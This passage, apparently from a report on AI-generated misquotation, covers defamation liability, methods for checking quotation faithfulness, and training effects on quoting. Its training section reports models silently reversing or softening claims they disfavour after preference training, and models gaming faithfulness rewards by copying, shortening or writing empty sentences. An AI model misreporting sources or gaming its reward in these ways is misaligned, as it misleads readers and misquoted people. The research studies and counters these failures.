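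The theory is weak as evidence. A model generates an account of its own design the same way it generates any other text, with no evident access to its makers' motives, and repeated questions about political bias make a confession more likely. Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced this one. Starbuck also has to persuade a jury that the system's account of itself was accurate, even though he alleges that it constantly fabricates.

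Treating the confession as Google's own statement, as the Munich court treated AI Overviews, would make Google responsible for it but would not mean that anyone who knew the facts had written it. If Google's engineers did target Starbuck, their messages and the system's instructions would be much better evidence than the confession, and he can now ask for them.

### Is it negligent not to check?

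In the United States, people who are not public figures can generally win a defamation case by proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose the assistant had attributed the line about hidden losses to the town's librarian, a private person who had given a short interview. The interview was in the assistant's input, and a simple program could have searched it for the sentence. The librarian could argue that leaving out this search was negligent, but no court appears to have decided the question.

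The case for negligence is easy to make with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a dispute over a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person should take a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

If one in 100,000 machine-made quotations is invented and causes $10,000 of harm, the expected harm is 10 cents per quotation. A text search to check a quotation costs a tiny fraction of a cent. These figures are made up, but the search is so cheap that it would be worth running even if they changed a lot.

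The Munich court provides some support. It thought Google could feasibly compare an AI Overview with its sources and criticized Google for not doing so even after the publishers complained. But it was deciding whether Google had a duty to check, and the injunction did not depend on negligence.

Such a search would also flag harmless differences, such as a translation or a removed "um". This is a minor problem because the assistant could drop the quotation marks when the search fails. The search also cannot check meaning, which is a more serious problem. It would pass version C even with the wrong speaker's name attached, and it cannot test "She said the council hid its losses", which has no quoted words to look for. A duty limited to searching for quotations might even encourage companies to replace them with paraphrases that are just as damaging and harder to check.

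The argument for liability is strong when a system misquotes a source it has, because it could have searched the source for the quoted words. Without the source, the system can't make that check, but a careful designer could still prevent it from using quotation marks. For paraphrases, a court would need evidence of how well the available checks work and what they cost.

Deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice, but skipping an easy check normally does not. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper that had accused a candidate for judge of misconduct without listening to recordings he had supplied or interviewing a key witness. An AI company that never thought of checking quotes is probably only careless, but one that switched off a working check because the check found too many errors would look more like it was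 deliberately avoiding the truth.

### Developer, deployer and republisher

In all these cases, the defendant both made the model and offered it to the public. For many summaries, though, a developer trains the model, another company deploys it in a meeting tool or news app, and a journalist or other user may republish the result.

| Party | What it controls | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and the model's general tendency to invent quotes | It did not choose the source or publish this summary |
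| Deployer | The source text, instructions, checks and labels | It did not choose the words and cannot retrain the model |
| Republisher | Whether a wider audience sees the quotation | It honestly relied on the tool |

The deployer is often in the best position to prevent a misquotation, since it knows which transcript the model received and can check the summary against it. If a newspaper publishes automatic summaries of its own interviews, Section 230 is unlikely to protect it, because the newspaper supplied the material and presents the result as its journalism. The Munich court's reasoning also fits such a newspaper fairly well, but the court emphasized that Google controlled the algorithms, and a newspaper that rents a model doesn't control the model's algorithms.

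The developer's responsibility is less clear. It may never see the interview or the summary, and the deployer may have ignored its advice, but only the developer can change the model itself. A separate Munich judgment on song lyrics, published in the legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025), held that the operators of a language model are responsible for outputs that infringe copyright. Under the judgment, control could pass to a user who provokes the output, but simple prompts are not enough. By analogy, the operator would be responsible for an invented quotation if the user had asked for "her key quotes", but might not be if the user had asked the model to invent a scandalous one. The judgment did not distinguish between a developer and a company that rents its model.

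A journalist who prints the invented quotation makes a new publication. American libel law generally holds people responsible for defamatory statements they repeat, even if they name the source, so attributing the quotation to ChatGPT would warn readers but would not be a complete defence. In *Walters*, the reporter's doubts about the accusation helped OpenAI, but if he had published it despite them, they could have been evidence that he acted with actual malice. A reporter who sincerely trusted the tool would have a better defence against a politician's claim, but might still be negligent towards the librarian. The New York Times reporter who misquoted Pierre Poilievre did not check what the AI tool had returned, and a court would probably consider that careless rather than malicious.

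Someone who only reposts a chatbot's answer online may have a defence under Section 230, which protects users as well as services when someone else provided the information. If the AI company created the quotation, the user can argue that it came from another provider. The same fact that exposes the company to liability would then protect the user. This defence is also untested in the cases discussed here.

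### Misquotations that harm no reputation

Most misquotations do no provable damage to a reputation, so a court would never have to decide how to divide responsibility for them. In the United States, the lack of provable damage probably rules out a claim over versions B and D, or over the invented quotation in favour of library fees, however negligent the company was.

German personality rights cover more of these cases. Since *Eppler*, a false attribution can violate someone's rights without dishonouring them, and the Munich court did not require fault for an injunction. Together, these rules could let the council leader stop an AI company from repeating the quotation about fees, even if nobody at the company knew about it. However, she might have to prove she never said it. The Munich court refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because the claim was not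 damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers had not shown it was false.

An injunction would not compensate the misquoted person. German law generally requires at least negligence for damages, and it awards money for injured personality rights only for serious violations. An order against one quotation would also not stop the assistant from inventing a different one.

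On 28 April 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that freedom of expression deserves less protection if the author did not intend what the words objectively meant (Schmitz-Berndt, 2026, *Federal Court of Justice*). The case concerned a sentence in the newspaper *taz* that seemed to include a lawyer among right-wing extremists at a demonstration. The newspaper later said the phrasing was misleading, and the judges suspected a punctuation error. They sent the case back to establish what the author had intended.

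Nobody at an AI company intends a particular generated sentence, so the same reasoning could weaken a company's free speech defence. The Munich court took a similar view a month later, giving less weight to an opinion that expressed an algorithm's result rather than a person's conviction. This adds little for false quotations, because the *Böll* decision had already held that freedom of opinion does not protect them. It could matter more for evaluative paraphrases, such as a summary stating that the council leader "has given up on the library".

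Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers another route, because a record of what an identifiable person said is personal data. Organizations must take reasonable steps to keep such data accurate, and people have a right to have errors corrected. Neither rule requires harm to reputation. The Munich publishers could not use the GDPR because it protects people, not companies. It also has exemptions for journalism. The council leader could ask the provider of a meeting tool to correct a stored summary. Correcting a chatbot is harder, because it may have no stored copy of the false quotation and could generate it again.

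## How faithfulness to a speaker is measured

Whether an AI company was careless in not checking a quotation depends partly on what the available checks can detect. The simplest check compares only the words. Others estimate whether the meaning was preserved, and a few also account for who was speaking. Most come from projects that had little to do with reported speech. Of the 134 papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 75% dealt with citing sources and only 13% with quoting them.

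### Matching the words

A verbatim check searches the source for the string inside the quotation marks. The council leader's version C passes, and versions D and E fail. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) explains that this method is appealing because a program can look up a copied string, but it has no way to check the answer if a model only points to a position in the source.

A strict search would reject a quotation over a capital letter or the shape of an apostrophe, so programs often ignore such differences. Ignoring them can change the result a lot. In the tests of clinical quotes by Zhang and colleagues, 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes passed, but only 44.8% matched the guidelines character for character. It made little difference for Claude Opus 5, since 99.5% of its quotes matched exactly.

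A fuzzy match accepts near misses. One common method counts edits, the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The similarity is then

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ number of words in the longer text)

Identical texts score 1. Suppose the council leader had said, "We have no plans to close the library", which is eight words. A summary that quotes her as saying "We have plans to close the library" reverses her meaning but deletes only one word, so it scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Another quotes her as saying "We are not planning to shut the library", which keeps her meaning but replaces four words ("have", "no", "plans" and "close"), so it scores only 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

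Rules that programs actually use have the same weakness. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that checks whether research papers are as original as their authors claim. If its language model finds the same idea in an earlier paper, it has to quote both papers, and a program verifies the quotes. The program works with anchors, which are stretches of the quote at least 20 characters long. An anchor counts as a hit if at least 60% of its words match the source. The program then calculates

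confidence = 0.7 × *c* + 0.3 × *h*

where *c* is the average share of matching words in the anchors that hit, and *h* is the share of anchors that hit. It halves the result if the matching passages are more than 300 tokens apart, and accepts the quote if the confidence exceeds 0.6.

If each library sentence is treated as one anchor, the reversed sentence gets a confidence of 0.7 × 5/7 + 0.3 = 0.8, because the unbroken run "plans to close the library" accounts for five of the seven words. The faithful rewording shares only four of its eight words with the source, so its anchor counts as a miss.

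*A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) uses a stricter rule, which allows edits of up to 15% of the quote's length, such as one edit in a seven-word quote (14.3%).

| Rule | "We have plans to close the library" | "We are not planning to shut the library" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fails | Fails |
| Edit similarity | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Edits of at most 15% | Passes | Fails |
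| OpenNovelty's confidence above 0.6 | Passes | Fails |

A higher threshold would not solve the problem. If she had said "We have, um, no plans to close the library", deleting "um" and deleting "no" would each count as one edit and produce the same score. But moving a clause takes many edits. Version D scores only 0.13 against her first sentence, mostly because it puts the condition about the grant at the end.

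Fuzzy matching is still good at catching passages that a model invented outright, because they seldom share most of their words with the source. *ChemQuests* (2025), a database of questions and answers drawn from chemistry papers, kept an answer only if it matched its source exactly or with a similarity above 80%. This filter removed 598 of 1,550 pairs, and a manual review of a tenth of the remaining pairs found an accuracy above 95%.

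Fuzzy matching is also useful for finding a passage. *TimeStampEval* (2025) matches quotes from the Congressional Record, the official account of debates in the US Congress, to recordings of those debates. An exact search often fails because the audio transcript contains errors and models told to quote verbatim still change punctuation or expand contractions. A program could use a fuzzy match to locate the speaker's sentence and then require an exact match before allowing quotation marks.

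String matching can show only whether certain words occur in a certain text, not whether a changed word matters, whether the quote is attributed to the right person, or whether the text accurately records the speech. For example, the Congressional Record sometimes differs from the audio, so a quote can match one and not the other.

### Scoring the meaning

Early automatic scores counted the words and phrases a summary shared with another text. Later ones compared numerical representations of words, so that "shut" could count as a match for "close". According to *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, both kinds can give a high score to a summary that changes a speaker's position from opposition to support, if the rest of the content is similar.

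Entailment scoring is meant to catch such reversals. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes the basic method, in which a model treats the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and estimates whether the hypothesis follows. When researchers first tried this on summaries in 2019, models trained on the standard sentence-pair datasets did poorly. Those datasets contain short texts, whereas a summary may combine points from across a long document. Later programs therefore check the summary one sentence or claim at a time.

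Version A, for example, contains the claims that the library might close next year, that this depends on the grant, and that the leader expected to find the money. A program compares each claim with the interview and combines the results. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the simplest formula:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

If version A also said that the council had already found a buyer for the building, it would score 3/4, or 0.75. A stricter program uses the lowest score of any claim, which here would be 0.

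Most test collections define a faithful summary by the strict rule, under which one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but the people who label them do not always follow it. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models score individual sentences in four such collections, then compared the scores with people's labels for whole summaries. The human labels tracked the average sentence score more closely than the lowest for all five models in two collections, but for only three of the five in the other two.

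The correlations were often close, so a manual review provides better evidence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou took summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence as unfaithful. An annotator reread 78 of these sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful. People had apparently approved the summaries because most of the content was right. That is a poor standard for reported speech, because a sentence that falsely quotes someone as confessing to fraud harms that person even if the rest of the summary is accurate.

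In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues distinguished intrinsic errors, where a summary misrepresents information in the source, from extrinsic errors, where it adds information that the source does not contain. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of frontier models, includes a test with 1,250 of their labelled summaries.

Distinguishing additions from contradictions is helpful for claims about the world, because an addition may be true. If a summary states that the library opened in 1962 and the interview never mentions it, the date could still be right. The distinction matters less for claims about a speaker. "She said the library opened in 1962" is false if she never said so, even if the date is right, and a complete transcript shows that she didn't. If the source is an article that quotes only part of the interview, she might have said it in the part the article left out.

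### How accurate model judges are

Many evaluators now use a language model to check summaries. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), for example, gives GPT-4.1 a financial text, a summary, and a list of ten error types, including flipped negations, facts attributed to the wrong entity, and omitted qualifiers. The researchers run the model twice and flag the summary if either run finds an error. The list at least tells the model to look for a missing "no", which string matching misses.

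The published accuracy of such judges depends heavily on the test. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the existing labels on 86% to 89% of news summaries in two collections. But only 18.4% of the summaries in the larger collection contained an error, so a program that approved every summary would have scored 81.6% on it.

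Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so a detector that approves everything scores 50%. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, used it to test detectors on sentences from summaries of news and other material. GPT-5 scored 75.4% and DeepSeek-R1 78.6%, ahead of several smaller models trained specifically for the task. GPT-5 caught 58% of the unfaithful sentences, and about four in ten of the sentences it flagged were faithful.

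Conversations are harder still. For *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 summarized 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and annotators marked the errors. The researchers then tested whether other models could tell which summaries contained each type of error. Four of the types concern what a speaker said:

| Error in the summary | Balanced accuracy, GPT-5 | Balanced accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
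|---|---|---|
| Credits the wrong speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Presents what a speaker said as fact | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Adds something that no speaker said | 62.8% | 64.7% |
| Changes the meaning of what a speaker said | 55.0% | 51.6% |

The two models used as judges did little better than guessing at detecting changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerated changes that the fairly strict human annotators did not, and acknowledge that better prompts might have helped. Both models date from 2025, so the results are a weak guide to what current models can do. But they show that a judge can score well at detecting errors in general and still be poor at detecting distorted remarks.

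Judges seem to do better when they are given less text. In the clinical study, Zhang and colleagues gave the judge only a question, one claim and the quotes offered in support of it. They measured its agreement with two human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa was 0.858 with one annotator and 0.810 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.853. This suggests that a program checking the council leader's summary should give the judge the relevant passage instead of the whole meeting. The choice of judge also mattered, as Grok 4.3's kappa with the original judge was lower, at 0.647.

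### What these scores miss about speakers

An entailment check can approve a claim attributed to the wrong speaker. Suppose an opposition councillor says at a meeting, "The library is finished", and the summary credits the remark to the council leader with "She said the library is finished". If the program removes "She said" before checking the claim against the whole transcript, it will find full support.

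A summary can also leave out a speaker and lose few points if another speaker took a similar position. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* addresses this by extracting everything the summary attributes to one speaker and comparing it with that speaker's contributions. The same method could work for a council meeting if the transcript labels the speakers correctly.

Even that condition needs its own measure, because the usual error rate for speech recognition counts wrong, missing and added words but ignores who said them. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) uses a version that also depends on the speaker labels, and requires each person to keep the same label from one meeting to the next. It does so for the good reason that a missing word only makes the record less complete, while a misattributed word can assign a commitment to the wrong person.

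Researchers disagree about whether presenting a speaker's opinion as fact is an error. Ding and colleagues treat a quotation with a clearly named source as reliable, so a summary may state its content with confidence. Under that rule, Copilot's answer could count as faithful even though it stated Alexandr Vondra's praise of NATO as fact. Ramnath and colleagues count presenting opinion as fact as an error and found it in 20.8% of their summaries, though they consider it acceptable when little is at stake. The first rule may suit a summary of background facts, but it is unsuitable for interviews, where speakers are often wrong and readers want to know who is making the claim.

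### A check with four scores

These failures suggest scoring a report of speech on its words, meaning, speaker and context separately.

| Score | What the checker compares |
|---|---|
| Words | Any text in quotation marks with the transcript, using an exact search |
| Meaning | Each claim with the passage it reports, including hedges and the kind of speech act |
| Speaker | The person named in the summary with the person whose view the passage expresses |
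| Context | The impression the summary gives with the impression after restoring what the speaker also said on the subject |

The context score is the restoration criterion used for version C, and needs a reader or a model standing in for one. Applied to the council leader's original remark, the check gives these results:

| Version | Words | Meaning | Speaker | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: might close without the grant, but she expected to find the money | No quotation | Pass | Pass | Pass |
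| B: she said it will close | No quotation | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C: "we may have to close the library next year" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D: "We might have to shut the library next year if the grant is not renewed." | Fail | Pass | Pass | Disputed |
| E: "The library is finished." | Fail | Fail | No passage to trace | Fail |
| F: may close if a grant is not renewed, no speaker named | No quotation | Pass | Fail | Disputed |

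Version C passes the check on meaning because the checker compares it only with the nine words it reports. A judge that compared it with the speaker's whole sentence might fail it on meaning for dropping the condition. Either way, the summary should include the condition. Versions D and F are disputed because they omit "I think we'll find the money", which some readers would take as a forecast and others as routine reassurance.

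Averaging the scores would hide what is wrong with each version. C and F each have one clear failure, but C needs more of her words and F needs her name. Removing the quotation marks and adding "she said" can repair D. A program should report each failure separately and hold back any summary that has one. Only version A would pass without a change or a second opinion.

Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and some of its parts are more reliable than others. The word search is nearly certain if the transcript is right. The speaker score depends on correct labels and on noticing when someone is quoting an opponent or playing a character, as Frederick Price was. Meaning and context require judgment, and *DIAL-SUMMER* gives little reason to trust a model from 2025 with that. A newsroom could run all four checks automatically but have an editor read whatever the program marks as failed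 or disputed, along with a sample of what it passes.

### When annotators disagree

All the accuracy figures above depend on the human labels being right. Ding and colleagues tried to make labels more precise by giving difficult cases their own categories. They collected 412 summaries, some written by GPT-5, and sorted each of the 2,044 sentences into one of seven categories. The examples here are invented.

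| Category | Meaning | Example from a summary of the council leader's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The source contains an equivalent for every point | Nobody at the council wants the library to close |
| Implicitly supported | It follows from the source, which does not state it | The library is still open |
| Out-dependent | It follows only with outside knowledge | The council's most expensive building may close |
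| Ambiguous | Different readings would put it in different categories | The leader predicted that the council would find the money |
| Fabricated | Neither the source nor outside knowledge supports it | The grant is worth £2 million |
| Contradicting | The source rules it out | The council wants to close the library |
| No fact | It makes no claim to check | Would you like to know more? |

Averaged across models, about 8% of the sentences were out-dependent. One called the golfer Jack Nicklaus a winner of the Masters Tournament, though the article mentioned only his green jacket. Anyone who follows golf knows that the winner receives one. This is harmless in a plain summary of the article. But if a speaker had mentioned only the jacket, "he said he won the Masters" would attribute a little of the model's knowledge to him, as in the example of the council's most expensive building.

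The researchers keep every plausible label for an ambiguous sentence, but they exclude ambiguous and out-dependent sentences from their main accuracy figures. GPT-5's accuracy of 75.4% therefore covers only the clearer cases. They also use a second measure, which includes those sentences, to test whether a detector ranks better-supported sentences above worse-supported ones. Models were consistently poor at recognizing either ambiguous or out-dependent sentences.

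Ding and colleagues do not report how often their two annotators agreed. The second annotator reviewed the first one's labels, and five language models flagged possible mistakes for rechecking, so the process was designed to produce one agreed label. In the clinical study, the kappa of 0.853 indicates strong agreement, but the annotators were judging short quotes. Two people re-examined disputed news summaries for Atasoy and colleagues, and agreed on 87.8% of 41 cases from one collection and 83% of 100 from the other. Both had read the models' explanations, which may have drawn them towards the same answer.

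Some disagreement is error. Most of the sentences that annotators reread for *Averaging Bias* turned out to be unfaithful when checked individually. When both models disagreed with the original label, Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other. More careful reading would presumably remove much of this error.

Other disagreements arise because the source is incomplete. One article in the Gray Zone collection reported Turkey as insisting that a Russian jet had "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and a summary changed "its airspace" to Syrian airspace. All the annotators in an earlier study had rejected the summary, but Ding and colleagues labelled it ambiguous because it is well supported or contradicted depending on what "its" refers to. So annotators can all agree about a sentence that has more than one reading. Turkey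 had said that the jet entered Turkish airspace, so a reader could resolve the ambiguity by looking up its claim.

A recording might also settle whether the council leader sounded confident when she said "I think we'll find the money", but it might not, and she may never have decided whether she was making a forecast or offering comfort. The German courts that disagreed about Eva Herman's press conference had her exact words and plenty of time, and more annotators would hardly have produced a single correct reading. If people still disagree after seeing the full context, it is reasonable to conclude that the speaker left the matter open. Taking a majority vote, as Atasoy and colleagues did when discussion failed, then makes an open question look settled.

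A summary of an ambiguous remark can still be clearly unfaithful. "She promised to find the money" is wrong whether the leader meant a forecast or a reassurance, because she committed herself to nothing. "She said she thought the council would find the money" is acceptable on both readings. A checker can ask whether the summary preserves the ambiguity, and annotators may be able to agree on that even if they disagree about what she meant.

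## Training and design choices that affect quoting

Developers can use an automatic faithfulness score to train a model as well as to test it. A model trained this way learns whatever raises the score, which may be accurate reporting or something easier, such as writing less. Training that isn't aimed at quotation also influences how a model reports speech.

### What each stage of training rewards

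Language models are first trained to predict text, a stage called pretraining. For each token in the training data, the program computes a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to that token, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Suppose the data include the council leader's "we may have to close the library next year", and the model gives "may" a probability of 0.6 after "we". The loss is −log 0.6 whether the remaining 0.4 went to "might", which would have kept her meaning, or to "will", which would have presented the closure as certain. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for estimating what a council leader would probably say, and version D is a very probable statement from a council leader.

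Developers have often trained summarizers on articles paired with reference summaries, which the model learns to imitate, including their faults. One widely used collection, XSum, takes the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary and treats the rest as the source. But an opening sentence often contains details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) reports that human raters considered a sample of these summaries fully supported only 23.6% of the time. Training on such pairs rewards a model for adding information that the source lacks. If an opening sentence quotes a phrase that doesn't appear in the rest of the article, the model also learns to write quotations that have no source.

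In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. This often involves a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the ratings. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn the same preference. A rater who compares two summaries without opening the transcript might well choose one with a lively quotation over one with a flat paraphrase, and couldn't tell if the quotation was invented.

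Raters can also push a model toward copying, depending on their instructions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early experiment with this kind of training, in which researchers told raters to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but did not ask them to penalize copying. The resulting summarizer mostly copied sentences from its source. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the researchers remarked that their model at least did not lie.

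### When a quotation is worth a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models make things up partly because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn a point whenever the search fails.

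"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model in advance that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence required. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and 3 points at 0.75 (the paper incorrectly prints 2).

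Quotation differs from a test question because a model that is unsure of the exact words can still paraphrase. The following scores are invented to illustrate the choice. A correct quote earns 1 point, a paraphrase 0.6 and a wrong quote −c. Quoting is then the better bet if

p − c(1 − p) > 0.6, which means p > (0.6 + c) ÷ (1 + c)

With no penalty (c = 0), a model gains by quoting whenever it is more than 60% sure of the words. With a penalty of 2, it has to be about 87% sure. A model might have an 81% chance of copying Sharon Graham's sentence about pay cuts correctly, so it should quote her if there is no penalty and paraphrase her if the penalty is 2.

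The penalty works only if the rater notices the mistake. If a rater catches one wrong quote in five and gives the others full marks, a wrong quote earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, even with a penalty of 2. Quoting then improves the model's expected score whenever its confidence is above one-third. A rater who never opens the source therefore rewards more guessing than a lenient rater who does. When the source is available, a text search can catch nearly every wrong quote, so the penalty is unusually easy to apply to quotations.

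Kalai and colleagues also explain why models make some errors even before any test rewards them for guessing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. A local politician's exact words often appear in only one article. Those words are more predictable than a birthday, but the argument still suggests that models will be unreliable when they quote such people from memory. The argument concerns incentives and statistics, however, and does not establish that any particular misquotation began as a guess.

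### Training that overrides the source

Preference training can also lead a model to change what a source says when the model has learned that the source is wrong or harmful. To test for this, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of short documents in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. Both documents in a pair used the same template and presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Models accept the claim in one document, and the claim in the other conflicts with it.

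The researchers had 22 model versions from eight families summarize the documents, and another model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary could add a disclaimer as long as it kept it separate. The main measure is the percentage-point gap between how often a model faithfully reported the acceptable claims and the conflicting ones.

When asked directly for a summary, every model reported acceptable claims faithfully more often than conflicting ones, with gaps ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, reporting 99.0% of the acceptable claims faithfully but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Larger models in the same family tended to have wider gaps. Llama 3.1 had a gap of 7.2 points in its 8-billion-parameter version and 26.1 in its 70-billion-parameter version, and telling the larger one to reason before summarizing widened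 its gap to 40.7.

The researchers tested copies of some open models saved at different stages of training. The gap grew most during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | Gap after training on example answers | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

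The kind of error also changed after DPO. On safety-related topics, the share of Tulu-3 70B's summaries that reversed the conflicting claim with no sign of the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data mark faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. Their experiments support this only in part. When they trained a model without the safety data, the gap after DPO fell by 7.5 points on safety topics but only from 21.8 to 20.2 points overall. Rebuilding the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was the better answer cut the overall gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of DPO itself from the effect of its data.

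The description of the changes as silent fits some models much better than others. On safety topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the conflicting documents, which a reader would easily notice, and reversed the claim in only 1.3%. The judge also counted summaries as failures if they changed "confirmed" to "claims", a change many editors would make when describing a doubtful study. In a test on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, seven models produced only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses. They still misreported many of the posts, but mostly by weakening the claims.

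None of the documents was an interview, so the figures do not measure misquotation. But the researchers also asked models to reproduce each conclusion almost word for word, which is close to quoting. Most of the open models had their smallest gaps on this task, whereas Claude Sonnet's rose to 45.4 points. Gaps were near zero on political and historical questions, where the models did not firmly favour one answer, so the council leader's remark about her library should be fairly safe from distortion. The risk is greater if another councillor tells the meeting that a new phone mast causes cancer. A model might tone down her claim or leave it out, and residents may need a record that she made it.

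An instruction to report the source faithfully helped most models but made five of fifteen worse. Without it, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction prohibited adding any knowledge or opinion, and the model's faithfulness on sensitive social topics fell by 26.3 points. An instruction that allowed a separate note of disagreement would presumably have worked better.

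### Rewards for faithful summaries

The most direct remedy is to reward a model for faithfulness. Roit and colleagues took a summarizer trained on XSum and gave it a higher reward the more probable a classifier considered it that the article entailed the summary. A second term kept the summarizer from drifting too far from its original behaviour:

reward = (1 − α) × entailment + α × closeness to the original model

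With α set to 0.1, the classifier accepted 94.7% of summaries, up from 63.9%. Human raters, who were told to reject a summary for even a slight deviation, found 56.6% supported, up from 27.3%. The classifier was far more lenient than the raters both before and after, but the summaries did improve. The raters also thought the new summaries covered the important points better. The new summaries were nearly a fifth shorter, and more of their words came from the article.

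Rewarding a model for supported sentences can encourage it to copy if nothing in the training limits copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages, with a reward equal to the share of sentences that a checker found supported. Before training, the checker rejected sentences the model wrote itself 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was an easy way to raise the reward.

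| Training | Supported sentences | Copied words | Average length | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% |

The plain reward produced an almost perfect faithfulness score, but the share of answers that contained the correct information fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Penalizing copying led the model to decline most questions and to write more empty sentences, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. "The council leader discussed the library" would satisfy the same reward, but residents would not learn what the leader said about it.

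Pham and colleagues solve this by giving credit only to sentences that the passages support, that the model did not copy, and that add something relevant to the question. They also compare sentences with one another instead of rewarding whole answers, so a copied sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five collections of questions, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. The largest model had only nine billion parameters.

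This method suits ordinary answers but would teach quotation badly. It treats a sentence as copied if at least half its words belong to exact matches of five words or more. "She said, 'we may have to close the library next year'" would earn nothing because nine of its eleven words are copied. Version D's longest match with her remark, "the library next year", is only four words, so it would earn credit if the checker found it supported. The reward would therefore favour an altered quote over a genuine one. Pham and colleagues did not design the method for quotation, and they note that plain faithfulness rewards already produce verbatim text where an application needs it.

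### Rewards for exact words

Another approach is to reward the copying itself. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) presents Quote-Tuning, a method in which a model writes several answers to each question. A program scores each answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that also occur in Wikipedia. It then pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length, and DPO trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring one.

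Llama 2 7B's score on questions people had typed into Google rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Its answers on a separate test were also more truthful, probably because Wikipedia is fairly reliable. It lost less than two points on each of four tests of general ability.

"Quoting" here means reproducing text from the training data, with or without quotation marks, so the method does not teach a model who said what. The score can also stay high when a small change alters the meaning. If a model dropped the word "not" from a long quotation and ended up with 200 characters, 152 of the 176 overlapping 25-character sequences would still match, for a score of about 86%. Only the 24 that span the gap would fail. Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the score does not distinguish many short matches from a few long ones.

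For summaries of speech, training a model to copy from the text it has just received is more useful. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to make models prefer answers that reuse the wording of a supplied passage. Their version of Llama 3 8B, trained on 365 examples, answered 92.8% of questions correctly on a test in which the passages contradict what models learned in training. The best competing method scored 80.2% after training on 18,000 examples.

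The test rewards a model for following the passage even when the passage is false. That is dangerous in a medical adviser, but a summarizer must do it to report speakers who are wrong. The method therefore encourages the opposite behavior from the preference training that Zahraei and colleagues criticize. Nobody appears to have tested whether it closes the gap they found.

### Letting software supply the words

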